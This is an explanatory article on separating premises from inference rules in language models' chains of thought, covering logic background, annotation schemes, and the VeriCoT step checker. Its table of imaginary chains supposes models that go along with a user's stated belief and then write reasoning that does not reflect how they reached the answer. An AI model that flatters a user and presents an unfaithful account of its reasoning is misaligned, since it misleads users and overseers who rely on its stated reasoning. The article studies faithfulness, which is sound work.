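# Whether language models' stated reasoning separates inference rules from premises

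## Premises, inference rules and written chains of reasoning

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out some reasoning before they answer a question. Part of this text gives the facts and assumptions the reasoning starts from, which logicians call premises. In the rest, the model draws conclusions from the premises by following general patterns, which logicians call inference rules. Anyone correcting a model's reasoning needs to tell the two apart, because a false premise and a bad inference rule need different repairs. The written premises and rules may also differ from the ones the model used to reach its answer.

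Suppose that Omar's health insurance covers the holder's children under 21, and that he asks a model whether his daughter Maya, who is 19, qualifies. The model might write:

> (1) Omar holds the policy, and Maya is his daughter.
> (2) Maya is 19, so she is under 21.
> (3) The holder's children under 21 qualify for cover.
> (4) So Maya qualifies for cover.

Line 1, line 3 and the first half of line 2 are premises, which the model takes from Omar's question and does not argue for. It infers that Maya is under 21 and that she qualifies. It marks both inferences with "so" but does not name the pattern behind either. Line 4 follows the pattern of inferring "a is G" from "every F is G" and "a is F", whatever F, G and a stand for. Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020), in *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, trained the early model GPT-2 on artificial arguments built from such patterns, and they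 call this one generalized modus ponens. A full logical proof would replace the single "so" in line 4 with three steps, each using a different rule. It would apply line 3 to Maya, join the facts about her with "and", and then draw the conclusion by plain modus ponens (from A, and if A then B, infer B).

*GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) defines a premise as information taken as given in an argument, "if only provisionally". A proof is a sequence of steps, each of which applies an inference rule to premises or to earlier results. Whether a statement is a premise depends on its role in a step, so "Maya is under 21" is a conclusion in line 2 and a premise for line 4. Premises are true or false, but an inference rule is neither. It is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and unsound otherwise.

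Line 3, unlike the other premises, is general. It has an if-then form (if someone is the holder's child and under 21, then they qualify), so it can be called a *conditional premise*. It is still a claim about the insurance policy, and could turn out to be false when checked against the policy.

The example also depends on unstated premises. Line 2 needs "19 is less than 21", and line 4 needs "a daughter is a child of her parent". Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Betz and colleagues give the example "Jerry is a mouse. Therefore, Jerry is afraid of cats."

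### Two meanings of "rule"

An insurer would call line 3 a rule, and so would many AI researchers. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) introduced the RuleTaker dataset and trained a model to answer true-or-false questions about small invented worlds. One world contains the fact "Bob is big" and the "rules" "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green", and the model has to decide whether Bob is green. The rules change from one problem to the next. The English rules express formulas such as is(?X, Young) ∧ is(?X, Round) → is(?X, Kind), which is a statement about youth, roundness and kindness. Betz and colleagues describe the "rules" in this line of work as generalized conditionals.

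Clark and colleagues nevertheless write that in their data "rules of inference are explicitly stated". The problems state conditional premises, but no rules of inference in the logician's sense. The model had to learn the pattern that leads from Bob being big to Bob being rough from its training examples.

The successor system, *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), writes out a proof along with its answer. The proof is a graph. For example, an arrow runs from the fact "Charlie is blue" to the rule "If someone is blue then they are kind", and another runs from that rule to the new fact "Charlie is kind". Facts and rules are both nodes, and they carry the same sort of label in the model's input (sent1, sent2 and so on). The arrows represent the inferences and have no labels. Such a proof lists all its premises but leaves the reader to work out the inference rules. This omission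 matters little in a dataset where nearly every step follows one pattern, but it would matter more in ordinary prose, where the patterns vary.

For comparison, the system in *Learning Symbolic Rules for Reasoning in Quasi-Natural Language* (2021), which worked on the RuleTaker problems, wrote the pattern separately, with placeholders. From "if something [B] then it [C]" and "[A] [B]", it concludes "[A] [C]", so the conditional premise is an input to the rule. Some of the patterns it learned still contain subject matter, such as one that applies only to conclusions about what somebody *needs*.

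### Carroll's regress

A model could try to settle the matter by writing its inference rules down as well, as extra lines. The logician and children's author Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), gave a reason why this cannot be carried through to the end. Achilles and the Tortoise take a fragment of Euclid:

- A: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.
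- Z: those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook. He now has three premises, but the step from them to Z relies on a further hypothetical, D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D too once Achilles has written it down, but still won't accept Z until he adds E, that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

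Each line Achilles adds is another sentence to reason from, but no added sentence can replace the act of inferring Z. *Logic, Language, and Calculus* (2020) describes the mistake as a confusion of two levels: modus ponens is a rule about the sentences of a language, whereas C is a sentence within that language and cannot by itself license the step to its conclusion. Similarly, in Omar's case, if the model adds "If lines 1 to 3 are true, then Maya qualifies", the text gains a premise, but using that premise requires modus ponens, which remains unwritten.

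A model can name the rule it uses, for example by writing "by modus ponens" beside line 4, which helps a reader check the step. But writing the label does not perform the inference, and a model can put the label on a step that does not follow the rule. No text, then, can state every rule it uses, so neither people nor machines can meet a demand for complete explicitness. How much goes into premises and how much into rules is open to choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains that some proof systems have complex axioms and simple rules, while others have many rules and few axioms or none. Readers can reasonably ask for a small, known set of rules, with everything else written out as premises.

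Philosophers disagree about what Carroll's story teaches. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, their introduction to a collection on the dialogue, report that over 120 years of discussion have produced no accepted resolution, and that many scholars doubt Carroll had a specific purpose in mind. Philosophers still dispute, for example, what justifies a rule of logic and what obliges anyone to follow it. The narrower point that an added premise cannot replace the rule that uses it does not depend on settling these disputes.

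### Data, warrants and the choice of logic

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin draws a different distinction, between *data* and *warrants*. Someone who makes a claim gives data in answer to the question "What have you got to go on?" A challenger who accepts the data can still ask "How do you get there?", and the answer is a warrant, a general statement that authorises the step from the data to the claim. In Toulmin's example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the datum is that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. Toulmin compares this distinction to the one courts make between questions of fact and questions of law.

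Applied to Omar's policy, this makes Maya's age and parentage the data and line 3 the warrant, so the dataset builders have a precedent for calling such sentences rules. Hitchcock (2002) argues in *Toulmin's Warrants* that a claim follows from the data *in accordance with* the warrant, which is not a premise of any kind, stated or unstated. The premise reading is more convenient for checking a model's work, because it puts everything that the policy document could refute among the premises. But it is a choice about how to lay out an argument, and Toulmin warned against rigid terminology here. He noted that the same English sentence can convey information in one setting, authorise a step in another, and sometimes do both at once.

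Hitchcock tried to separate data from warrants in 50 arguments sampled at random from scholarly books and had difficulty with only one, although critics of Toulmin have said that nobody can tell the two apart in practice. The result is encouraging, but it rests on one analyst's judgement, and he was looking for *a* warrant that would fit, when usually several do. For example, someone might argue that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The general rule behind this argument might concern anything no more dangerous than alcohol, anything no more dangerous than some legal thing, or marijuana alone. Hitchcock concludes that it is a mistake to ask which of these the argument really assumes. That seems right for a written argument, but the question matters more for a language model, because a particular computation produced the answer and the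 candidate rules would give different answers about other substances.

The border between premises and inference rules also depends on the logic that the reader uses. "He is a father, so he is a parent" can be read in two ways. On one reading, it is a complete inference from a single premise, and it is good because of what "father" and "parent" mean. Philosophers call this a material inference. On the other, it is a formal inference with an unstated premise, "all fathers are parents", and the conclusion follows by generalized modus ponens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a parallel case, the step from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son" to "Peter is Greg's cousin". The first cannot be true while the second is false, yet many logicians deny that the step is deductively valid, because it depends on family concepts and would fail if other words replaced them. Whether it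 counts as valid depends on which words count as logical vocabulary. Alfred Tarski, whose 1936 definition of logical consequence is still the standard one, left open whether there is a principled way to choose those words.

Omar's example contains the same ambiguity, in the unstated step from "daughter" to "child". Two people annotating the four lines could agree about every word and still count different numbers of premises.

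The choice of logic can change which conclusions follow from the same premises. Suppose that Omar also has a son, Leo, who is 23. Line 3 does not settle whether Leo qualifies, because the policy might contain another clause, perhaps for students. But RuleTaker uses a closed-world assumption, which counts any fact that the premises do not prove as false, so the correct answer there would be that Leo does not qualify. Tafjord and colleagues built a second version of the data with the same premises but an open-world assumption, under which the correct answer is "unknown".

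### How a model comes to write a chain

A model's written reasoning is usually called its *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer. The term comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. When they placed eight worked examples before a mathematics problem, large models imitated the format and solved many more problems. A language model generates each piece of text based on everything before it, so the steps it has already written affect what it writes next. To test whether this matters, Wei and colleagues had one model, LaMDA, give its reasoning after the answer, and it did about as well as with no reasoning. It did no better when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps.

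*Reasoning models* no longer need worked examples. Their developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain before answering. The model tries many problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a well-known training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero without any human-written reasoning to copy. A fixed program rewarded correct final answers (ones that matched the known solution, or code that ran properly) and the use of a format that separates the reasoning from the answer. R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and switched between languages, so for the full R1 model DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected examples and added a reward for staying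 in one language.

In the reasoning stage, the rewards covered the answer, the format and the language. None required the model to state its premises, name a rule or report how it had reached the answer. If chains from such a model separate premises from rules, they do so because that helped the model get answers right or because the text it learned from already separated them.

### Valid steps, true premises and faithfulness

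A chain can be good or bad in three ways that are easy to confuse. Its steps are *valid* if the premises of each step entail its conclusion, meaning that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Its *premises are true* if they match the facts, or the problem as the user set it. It is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what produced the model's answer. A reader can check validity from the text, once the logic is fixed and the unstated premises are supplied, but checking whether the premises are true requires looking at Omar's policy, and checking faithfulness requires some investigation of the model itself.

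Tafjord and colleagues used the word "faithful" in this last sense, for proofs that reflect a model's internal decisions "rather than a post-hoc rationalization". One version of their system partly fits this description. It derives one new fact at a time, adds that fact to the problem, and assembles the proof from the steps it took. However, what happens inside the network during each step remains hidden.

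A correct answer does not settle the matter either. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains that ended in the right answer and found that 48 were correct throughout and two reached the answer by coincidence. They checked the written logic and mathematics, but wrote that how the model had computed its answers was still "an open question".

The table gives four imaginary chains about Omar's family. The true limit is 21, Maya is 19 and Leo is 23, and the logic is ordinary open-world logic.

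| Text of the chain | How the model reached its answer | Steps valid? | Premises true? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The holder's children under 25 qualify. Leo is Omar's son and is 23. So Leo qualifies. | Omar had mentioned that he was sure Leo qualified, and the model went along with him. | Yes | No | No |
| The holder's children under 21 qualify. Leo is 23. So Leo does not qualify. | The answer to every earlier question in the conversation was "no", and the model repeated it. | No | Yes | No |
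| The holder's children under 21 qualify. Maya is 22. So Maya does not qualify. | The model misread Maya's age and then reasoned just as written. | No | No | Yes |
| Lines 1 to 4 of the original example. | Omar had mentioned that he was sure Maya qualified, and the model went along with him. | Yes | Yes | No |

The third chain has the worst reasoning in the table, but it is the most useful for repairing the model because it shows where the error came from. The fourth chain would pass any check of its logic and facts, even though the model didn't reach its answer by working through the policy. If it had, it could have written exactly the same four lines.

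## How to mark the premises and rules in a chain of reasoning

To mark a chain of thought, an annotator (a person or another language model) splits the text into single claims, labels each one as stated or derived, links each derived claim to its premises, and then names the inference rule behind each link. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) did nearly all of this with a short program.

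### Saparov and He's program

The program works because Saparov and He designed the language in which the problems are written. Each problem in their dataset, PrOntoQA, describes a small world with statements such as "Each cat is a carnivore" and includes a question, such as whether Fae the cat is herbivorous. A simple grammar turns logical formulas into these English sentences, and the program can apply it in reverse to turn each sentence of a model's chain into a formula. For example, "Cats are carnivores" becomes ∀x(cat(x) → carnivore(x)), or "for every x, if x is a cat, then x is a carnivore".

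The program goes through the formulas in order. If a formula matches a statement in the problem, the program records an axiom step, which has no premises. If the formula is new, the program searches the problem and the chain so far for a conditional premise that would yield it. It then checks whether that premise's condition holds, repeating the search if necessary. When the search succeeds, the program returns the premises and the number of steps it used. The only deduction rule is the generalized modus ponens of Omar's line 4, and Saparov and He call each application of it a "hop".

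The chain "Fae is a cat. Cats are carnivores. Fae is a carnivore." contains two axiom steps and one hop. All three are plain assertions, so the wording doesn't distinguish the axiom steps from the hop.

Saparov and He then label each step for validity, size and usefulness. In these examples, the goal is to prove that Fae is not herbivorous.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly valid | Follows by hops alone | Fae is a cat and cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore. |
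| Broadly valid | Follows, but only with a further rule | Cats are carnivores and carnivores are mammals, so cats are mammals. |
| Invalid | Does not follow | Fae is a carnivore, so Fae is a cat. |
| Atomic | Takes exactly one application of a rule | Fae is a carnivore and carnivores are mammals, so Fae is a mammal. |
| Non-atomic | Skips at least one intermediate conclusion | Fae is a cat, so Fae is a mammal. |
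| Misleading | Starts from premises in the reference proof but reaches a conclusion outside it | Fae is a carnivore and carnivores are mammals, so Fae is a mammal. |

One step can have several labels. The last example is strictly valid and atomic, but it is also misleading because being a mammal has no bearing on whether Fae eats plants.

Saparov and He tested GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, and only the largest model did better than chance. On problems that needed five hops and used invented words such as "wumpus", 93.2% of that model's steps were strictly valid and 5.9% were invalid. When a proof failed, the first departure from the reference proof was most often a misleading step, in which the model applied the rule correctly but to premises that didn't help prove the conclusion. The longer the model stayed off the reference proof, the less likely it was to return to it.

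Reasoning models backtrack far more readily. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) counted an average of 19.1 places per chain where such a model checked a recent step before reaching an answer. In these chains, 79.6% of the faulty steps had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. The label "misleading" fits such text poorly because it implies that there is a single right path and that every departure from it is a mistake.

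Planning a long proof remained hard for later models. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) found that reasoning models' accuracy on proofs in ordinary language dropped sharply as the proofs became more complex. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models write proofs in propositional logic for a proof checker. On a challenge set of 50 problems, Gemini 3.1 solved six, GPT-5.2 three, Gemini 3 one, and the other models none. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

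Saparov and He's program counts any sentence its grammar cannot parse as an incorrect step. For ordinary prose, an annotator has to make each of the four decisions separately.

### Cutting the text into claims

The simplest unit to label is the sentence. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) split chains into sentences for a tool that helps users find errors. They then set aside sentences with nothing to check, such as "This seems reasonable". Sentences are easy to find again in the original text, and two annotators will rarely disagree about where one ends. But a sentence can contain both a premise and a conclusion, as Omar's line 2 does ("Maya is 19, so she is under 21"), and then a single label has to cover both.

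Lee and colleagues split a sentence wherever its clauses have different functions. In "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", the first clause gives a result and the second introduces a check. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), who studied chains that solve logic puzzles, divided the text more finely, into single claims of a fixed form such as "there is a tent in row 2, column 3". One sentence can contain many of these claims, and writing out the solution to a standard sudoku takes 81. Each claim can be true or false by itself, so a puzzle program can check most of them.

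Finding such claims takes judgement, however. Berdoz and colleagues used pattern matching and the model GPT-5.2, and repeated the extraction three times on the same chain. They measured the overlap between two sets of claims as the number in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged between 0.79 and 0.98, depending on which model had written the chain. With other models as extractors, it fell as low as 0.65.

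The annotator also has to decide how much of the chain to keep. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026), a study of multilingual mathematical reasoning, keeps only the path to the model's final conclusion. Its instructions exclude false starts and any given fact that a later equation already contains. The resulting graphs are compact, but they are a poor guide to whether the chain kept its premises separate, because a premise that appears only inside "16 − 7 = 9" has merged with the calculation. It is safer here to keep every claim, including redundant ones and ones the model later retracts, as Berdoz and colleagues do.

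### Sorting stated claims from derived ones

Words such as "since" and "so" help sort the claims in a chain, but chains often omit them. Lee and colleagues sort claims by where their content comes from. A claim that repeats the problem or an earlier step is a restatement. A claim that brings in background knowledge and uses nothing from the problem or earlier steps is a fact. If it also uses something from the problem or an earlier step, it is reasoning, even if the inference is trivial. By this test, "2^10 is 1024" is a fact, although someone had to calculate it. A claim that the model presents as possibly untrue, for example after "suppose", is an assumption.

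The test separates premises the user supplied from those the model added. This is useful because a reader can compare the user's premises with the question but has to look up the model's.

Berdoz and colleagues start with a list of rules for the puzzle. They count a claim as derived if any rule on the list could plausibly explain it, even if the chain leaves out some of the premises. They count it as stated only if no rule could explain it. This works for a puzzle, where the clues are known and everything else should follow from them. In open-ended prose, it would overcount inferences, because an annotator can think of a rule to explain almost any remark.

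Solvers often suppose something in order to refute it, so assumptions need special treatment. Berdoz and colleagues mark "suppose there is a tent here" as *tentative* and put it in a numbered branch, along with everything the model infers from it. Claims in a branch can serve as premises for the main line only through a rule called tentative discharge. If the branch ends in a contradiction, this rule takes the assumption and the contradiction as inputs and adds the opposite of the assumption to the main line, a pattern logicians call proof by contradiction.

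The same rule name also applies when a model assumes there is a tent, finds no contradiction and concludes that the tent is really there. This inference is unsound, because a false assumption may not have led to a contradiction yet. So an annotator can correctly name an invalid step.

### Linking each derived claim to its premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that meets two conditions:

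- *Verifiability:* the set alone is enough to check the step.
- *Minimality:* without any one member of the set, nobody could check the step.

The premises of a step are the part of what came before that is necessary and sufficient for that step. Linking each step to its premises turns a plain chain into what the paper calls a premise-augmented reasoning chain.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested two ways of having a model identify each step's premises. In the first, the model reads the question and all the steps so far, then lists the newest step's premises in one answer. In the second, it judges separately whether each earlier step is a premise. On correct solutions to school maths problems, GPT-4o found 93.7% of the premises with the first method (recall), and 89.4% of the steps it listed were premises (precision). The second method raised recall to 99.0% but lowered precision to 75.3%, because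 the model also included premises of premises. It also needs far more queries, since their number grows with the square of the chain's length.

Precision was lower on harder problems. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the open model Llama 3.1 70B had a recall of 96.8% and a precision of 69.8%. Mukherjee and colleagues regard recall as more important, because a missing premise prevents anyone from checking a step and an unnecessary one does not. This is reasonable for finding errors, but both mistakes mislead a reader who wants to know what a conclusion depends on. The figures measure agreement with reference links produced by another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers inspected 71 samples by hand and disagreed with o1-preview's premises in four.

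Linking each step to its premises makes errors easier to find. Mukherjee and colleagues had models check the logic of each step against its premises alone, rather than the whole chain, as is usual. GPT-4o's average accuracy at classifying steps rose from 68.5% to 79.8% on the school problems and from 66.5% to 76.5% on MATH. The largest gains came on "accumulation errors", steps that follow correctly from a wrong premise. In failed solutions to the school problems, Llama 3.1 70B recognised 12% of these errors when it read the full chain and 57.5% when it used its own premise links. The program finds them by tracing the links back to an earlier mistake.

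However, with links, the models also marked more correct steps as wrong. On correct solutions to MATH problems, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse on MATH overall with links than without.

Chen and colleagues applied the same linking method to 13 longer chains, with 2,030 sentences in total, as part of a system that also looks up facts and checks logic with a solver. The system caught 80.1% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as wrong, compared with 65.8% for the better of two methods that only prompted GPT-5. But only 30.6% of its alarms were correct, compared with 43.2% for the prompting method. The links may not have caused the false alarms, since the solver raised an alarm at any unstated assumption. In a survey Chen and colleagues ran before building the system, four of nine experienced users also had trouble tracing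 premises to conclusions where a chain branched or corrected itself.

Trained annotators do better. Lee and colleagues had two people mark each of 31 chains and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure their agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.885 for the types of claim and 0.919 for the links. However, one of the researchers had already divided the text into units for the annotators, so these figures leave out disagreement about where a claim begins and ends. Most of the remaining disagreements were about whether a unit was reasoning or something else, such as a plan.

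Models were less reliable at marking links than types. The best models Lee and colleagues tried reached F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.865 for types and 0.646 for links. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports better results for a different set of labels, such as "hypothesis" and "evidence". People agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with the labelling model 95.7% of the time. An expert had revised the model's instructions until its labels matched the expert's reading, which may partly explain the 95.7% figure.

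### Naming the inference rule

Many annotation schemes show which claims a conclusion depends on but not which rule leads to it. Lee and colleagues, for example, distinguish 14 kinds of link in their graphs, but a single kind, "infer", covers deduction, calculation and generalisation from examples.

Berdoz and colleagues name the rule behind each derived claim. Their benchmark has 21 kinds of grid puzzle, and they analysed reasoning graphs for one of them, Tents, in which the player places tents next to trees so that no two tents touch and each row and column holds a given number. They built the graphs from the chains of open models, because closed models' chains are usually hidden. For each derived claim, GPT-5-mini chose one rule from a fixed list, such as "this cell has no tent because it would touch another tent" or "this cell has no tent because its row is full", and named the earlier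 claims that the rule used. If the chain relied on a premise that did not appear in the text, GPT-5-mini added a placeholder for it.

The puzzle program can check claims but not the links between them, so Berdoz and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen rule applications by hand. They judged 151 (75.5%) fully correct, counting even one missing premise as a failure. Most faults were missing premises, and few were invented connections. Still, if errors occurred independently at this rate, five rule applications in a row would all be correct only about a quarter of the time.

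They also looked at how the share of stated claims relates to the quality of the reasoning, using 85 solved Tents puzzles. Their measure of quality, which they call efficiency, is

η = (log|V| − H) / (log|V| − log|C\*|)

where |V| is the number of claims in the chain and |C\*| is the number needed to write down the solution. To calculate H, imagine one unit of weight, shared equally among the claims that have no premises. The weight flows along the links towards the conclusions and divides equally wherever they fork. H is the entropy of the weight across all the claims, which is high when the weight spreads over many of them. A focused chain has an η near 1, and a scattered chain has a lower one.

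Efficiency was lower in chains with a larger share of stated claims and higher in chains with a larger share of restated claims. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that models reason in a more structured way when they return to earlier claims than when they state new ones. But the formula probably produces part of this result, because the weight starts at the stated claims and is divided among more of them when there are more. The finding also comes from only one puzzle and three models.

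Most of the names on the Tents list mix an inference rule with a conditional premise. For example, "No two tents touch" is a premise about the puzzle, and applying it to a particular cell also requires an inference rule, generalized modus ponens. Mixing them is harmless in a puzzle whose rules nobody disputes. In Omar's case, a rule called "qualifies because under 21" would treat the policy clause as part of an inference rule, when the clause is the premise Omar most needs to check.

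A list of purely logical rules avoids this problem. Yu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *P-FOLIO*, had six people with a background in formal logic write 1,430 proofs. For each step, they recorded the one or two premises, the conclusion and the rule. *Multi-LogiEval* (2024), a test of multi-step reasoning, gives the patterns behind some of the same names:

- *Hypothetical syllogism:* from P → Q and Q → R, infer P → R.
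- *Disjunctive syllogism:* from "P or Q" and "not P", infer Q.

To choose among such patterns, an annotator can replace the subject matter with letters and see which pattern fits. This is slow and easy to get wrong. Proofs of six steps or more took about an hour each, and some annotators confused hypothetical syllogism with universal instantiation, which applies a general statement to a particular thing. In a sample proof that Yu and colleagues published, one step goes from "All skyscrapers are in urban areas" to the claim that something outside an urban area is not a skyscraper. The step is labeled modus tollens, which needs two premises (from P → Q and not Q, infer not P). But it has only one premise, and it fits transposition, another pattern on the same list.

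Different schemes also use different names for the same pattern. Saparov and He would call the step from "Fae is a cat" and "Cats are carnivores" to "Fae is a carnivore" a hop or modus ponens. Betz and colleagues would call it generalized modus ponens, and the *P-FOLIO* sample labels a step of the same form universal instantiation. Counts of how often models use each rule are therefore hard to compare across datasets.

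### Omar's four lines, marked

Cutting Omar's example into single claims gives six.

| Claim | Status | Premises | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Omar holds the policy. | Stated | None | None |
| 1b. Maya is Omar's daughter. | Stated | None | None |
| 2a. Maya is 19. | Stated | None | None |
| 2b. Maya is under 21. | Derived | 2a and a placeholder | Comparison of numbers |
| 3. The holder's children under 21 qualify for cover. | Stated | None | None |
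| 4. Maya qualifies for cover. | Derived | 1a, 1b, 2b, 3 and a placeholder | Generalized modus ponens |

The derived claims are easy to tell from the others here because "so" introduces both of them. Claim 2a is not a premise of claim 4, since 2b already supplies what claim 4 needs. A model that checked each earlier claim separately might well list 2a as a premise of claim 4. The placeholders stand for the example's two unstated premises, one about the numbers and one about daughters.

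Saparov and He's program would reject both inferences, because it would find no premise that leads from 19 to "under 21" and could not reach claim 4 without claim 2b. A human reader readily accepts both steps, so the rejections reflect what the chain leaves unstated more than any mistake in it.

### Where marking fails

Restated claims make the links ambiguous. Suppose the model had written "Remember that Maya is under 21" just before line 4. Claim 2b would then occur twice, and either occurrence could serve as a premise. Including both would break the minimality condition, because either could be dropped, and the definition doesn't specify which to keep. Lee and colleagues choose the earliest occurrence by convention. Berdoz and colleagues link each restatement to the occurrence before it, and merge most repeats when they calculate their measures.

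Merging repeated statements of a claim is harmless as long as the claim keeps the same status. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study examined a chain in which DeepSeek-R1 introduced a baseball statistic with "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as an established fact, with no new evidence in between. A graph that merges the two statements does not show that change.

Another difficulty is that one sentence can contain several inferences. The model might have written only "Maya is Omar's 19-year-old daughter, so she qualifies." The "so" would then cover comparing ages, inferring that a daughter is a child, and applying a policy clause that the sentence does not mention. An annotator can label the whole sentence non-atomic, which leaves the individual rules unidentified, or write out the intermediate claims, which adds text that the model never produced. Models sometimes combine steps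 in this way even when the examples in their prompt do not. In Saparov and He's five-hop problems with invented words, 2.4% of InstructGPT's steps were non-atomic, although every example took one step at a time.

When the chain names no rule, as in Omar's example, the annotator supplies the name in the last column. Berdoz and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions that encourage it to look for a derivation even when premises are missing. If the puzzle-solving model guessed where to place a tent, the graph might show an inference with a placeholder. Yu and colleagues noticed in a pilot study that different annotators sometimes wrote different proofs of the same conclusion. If a model writes only the premises and the conclusion, its text fits all of those proofs equally well.

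Agreement between annotators cannot show which rule or premises the model used, since two people may read a text the same way and both be wrong about what produced it. Lee and colleagues compared their marked links with a measure of influence inside the model: they hid one step from the model and recorded how much this changed the probabilities of the words in a later step. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B on competition maths, these scores predicted the marked links no better than guessing that each step depends on the few steps just before it. Part of the mismatch may come from the measure, because the distance between two steps strongly affects the score. Even so, the comparison does not support the idea that the model relied on the links a reader sees in the text.

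## How to check each step and find the premises left unstated

In the marked version of Omar's example, two placeholders stand for premises that the steps need but the text omits. To check such a step, someone has to write out the missing premise, confirm that the conclusion then follows, and judge whether the premise is true. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates the first two tasks and attempts the third. A language model translates each step into a logical formula and suggests missing premises, and a program called a solver works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together.

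### How VeriCoT checks a step

VeriCoT goes through a chain in order and keeps a list of established statements, which starts empty. It handles each step as follows:

1. *Translation.* The language model writes the step as a formula in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "if", "every" and "some". It uses the vocabulary of the earlier formulas where it can and otherwise adds new terms, with up to three attempts.
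2. *Consistency test.* The solver checks whether the established statements entail that the formula is false.
3. *Entailment test.* The solver checks whether the established statements entail the formula. If they do, the step passes and joins the list.
4. *Premise search.* If the established statements settle nothing either way, the language model suggests supporting premises from the question, from any attached document or from common sense. VeriCoT translates these, discards any that conflict with the list, and repeats the entailment test with the rest added.

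A step that fails gets one of three labels. It is *untranslatable* if the model could not express it in the solver's language, a *contradiction* if the established statements entail that it is false, and *ungrounded* if the search found no premises that would make it follow. A chain passes only if every step passes.

The solver, Z3, can handle logic and arithmetic but contains no information about benefits, mice or tax. Everything about the subject matter must therefore appear as a premise, while the inference rules stay in the solver and are the same for every chain. This strictly separates premises from rules, but Z3 can establish that a conclusion follows without identifying the rule a human reader would see in the step, such as modus ponens.

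### A worked example

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a question much like Omar's. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. Under the terms of an attached document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for benefits. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. The model's chain has four steps.

**Step 1: "Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob."** The translation is

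birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie)

The list of premises is still empty, so nothing entails this formula. The search finds the same information in the question and adds it as a premise. The step then passes because it is identical to that premise.

**Step 2: "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023."** The translation is

age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18

The list contains a birth year but nothing that connects birth years to ages. The search supplies a premise from common sense, that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year:

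∀x, y. age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

With Charlie for x and 2023 for y, this gives an age of at most 2023 − 2005 = 18.

**Step 3: "A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies."** The translation, in which ∃y means "there is some y", is

∀x. (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y. (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x)

The search finds the document's eligibility clause, which has the same form as the step but with "age(x, 2023) < 21". Anyone aged 18 or younger is under 21, so the clause entails the step.

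**Step 4: "Therefore, Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023."** The translation is Qualifies(charlie). Steps 1 to 3 entail it, so the search adds no premises.

VeriCoT ends with a list of three premises and their sources. The first and third were already in the question and the document, but the second, about ages and birth years, had not been written down anywhere.

Feng and colleagues add that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if step 2 had given Charlie's age as "at most 15". That is wrong for the premise as they wrote it, which only sets an upper limit of 18. An age of 15 or less is compatible with that limit, so the correct label is ungrounded. A fuller premise, that a person's age is the difference in years or one less, would make Charlie 17 or 18 and produce the contradiction. The label on a bad step can therefore depend on how the system words an unstated premise.

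### What the three labels catch

Ungrounded steps were the most common failure. In one ProofWriter problem, the model wrote that the mouse eats the tiger and that "no other eating relationships exist". VeriCoT found no support for the second claim and marked the step as ungrounded. The problem contradicts that claim with the sentence "The rabbit eats the dog", but VeriCoT had not yet added that sentence to its list. So "ungrounded" can cover false claims as well as unsupported ones. The conclusion did not depend on the claim, and the chain passed after the model removed it.

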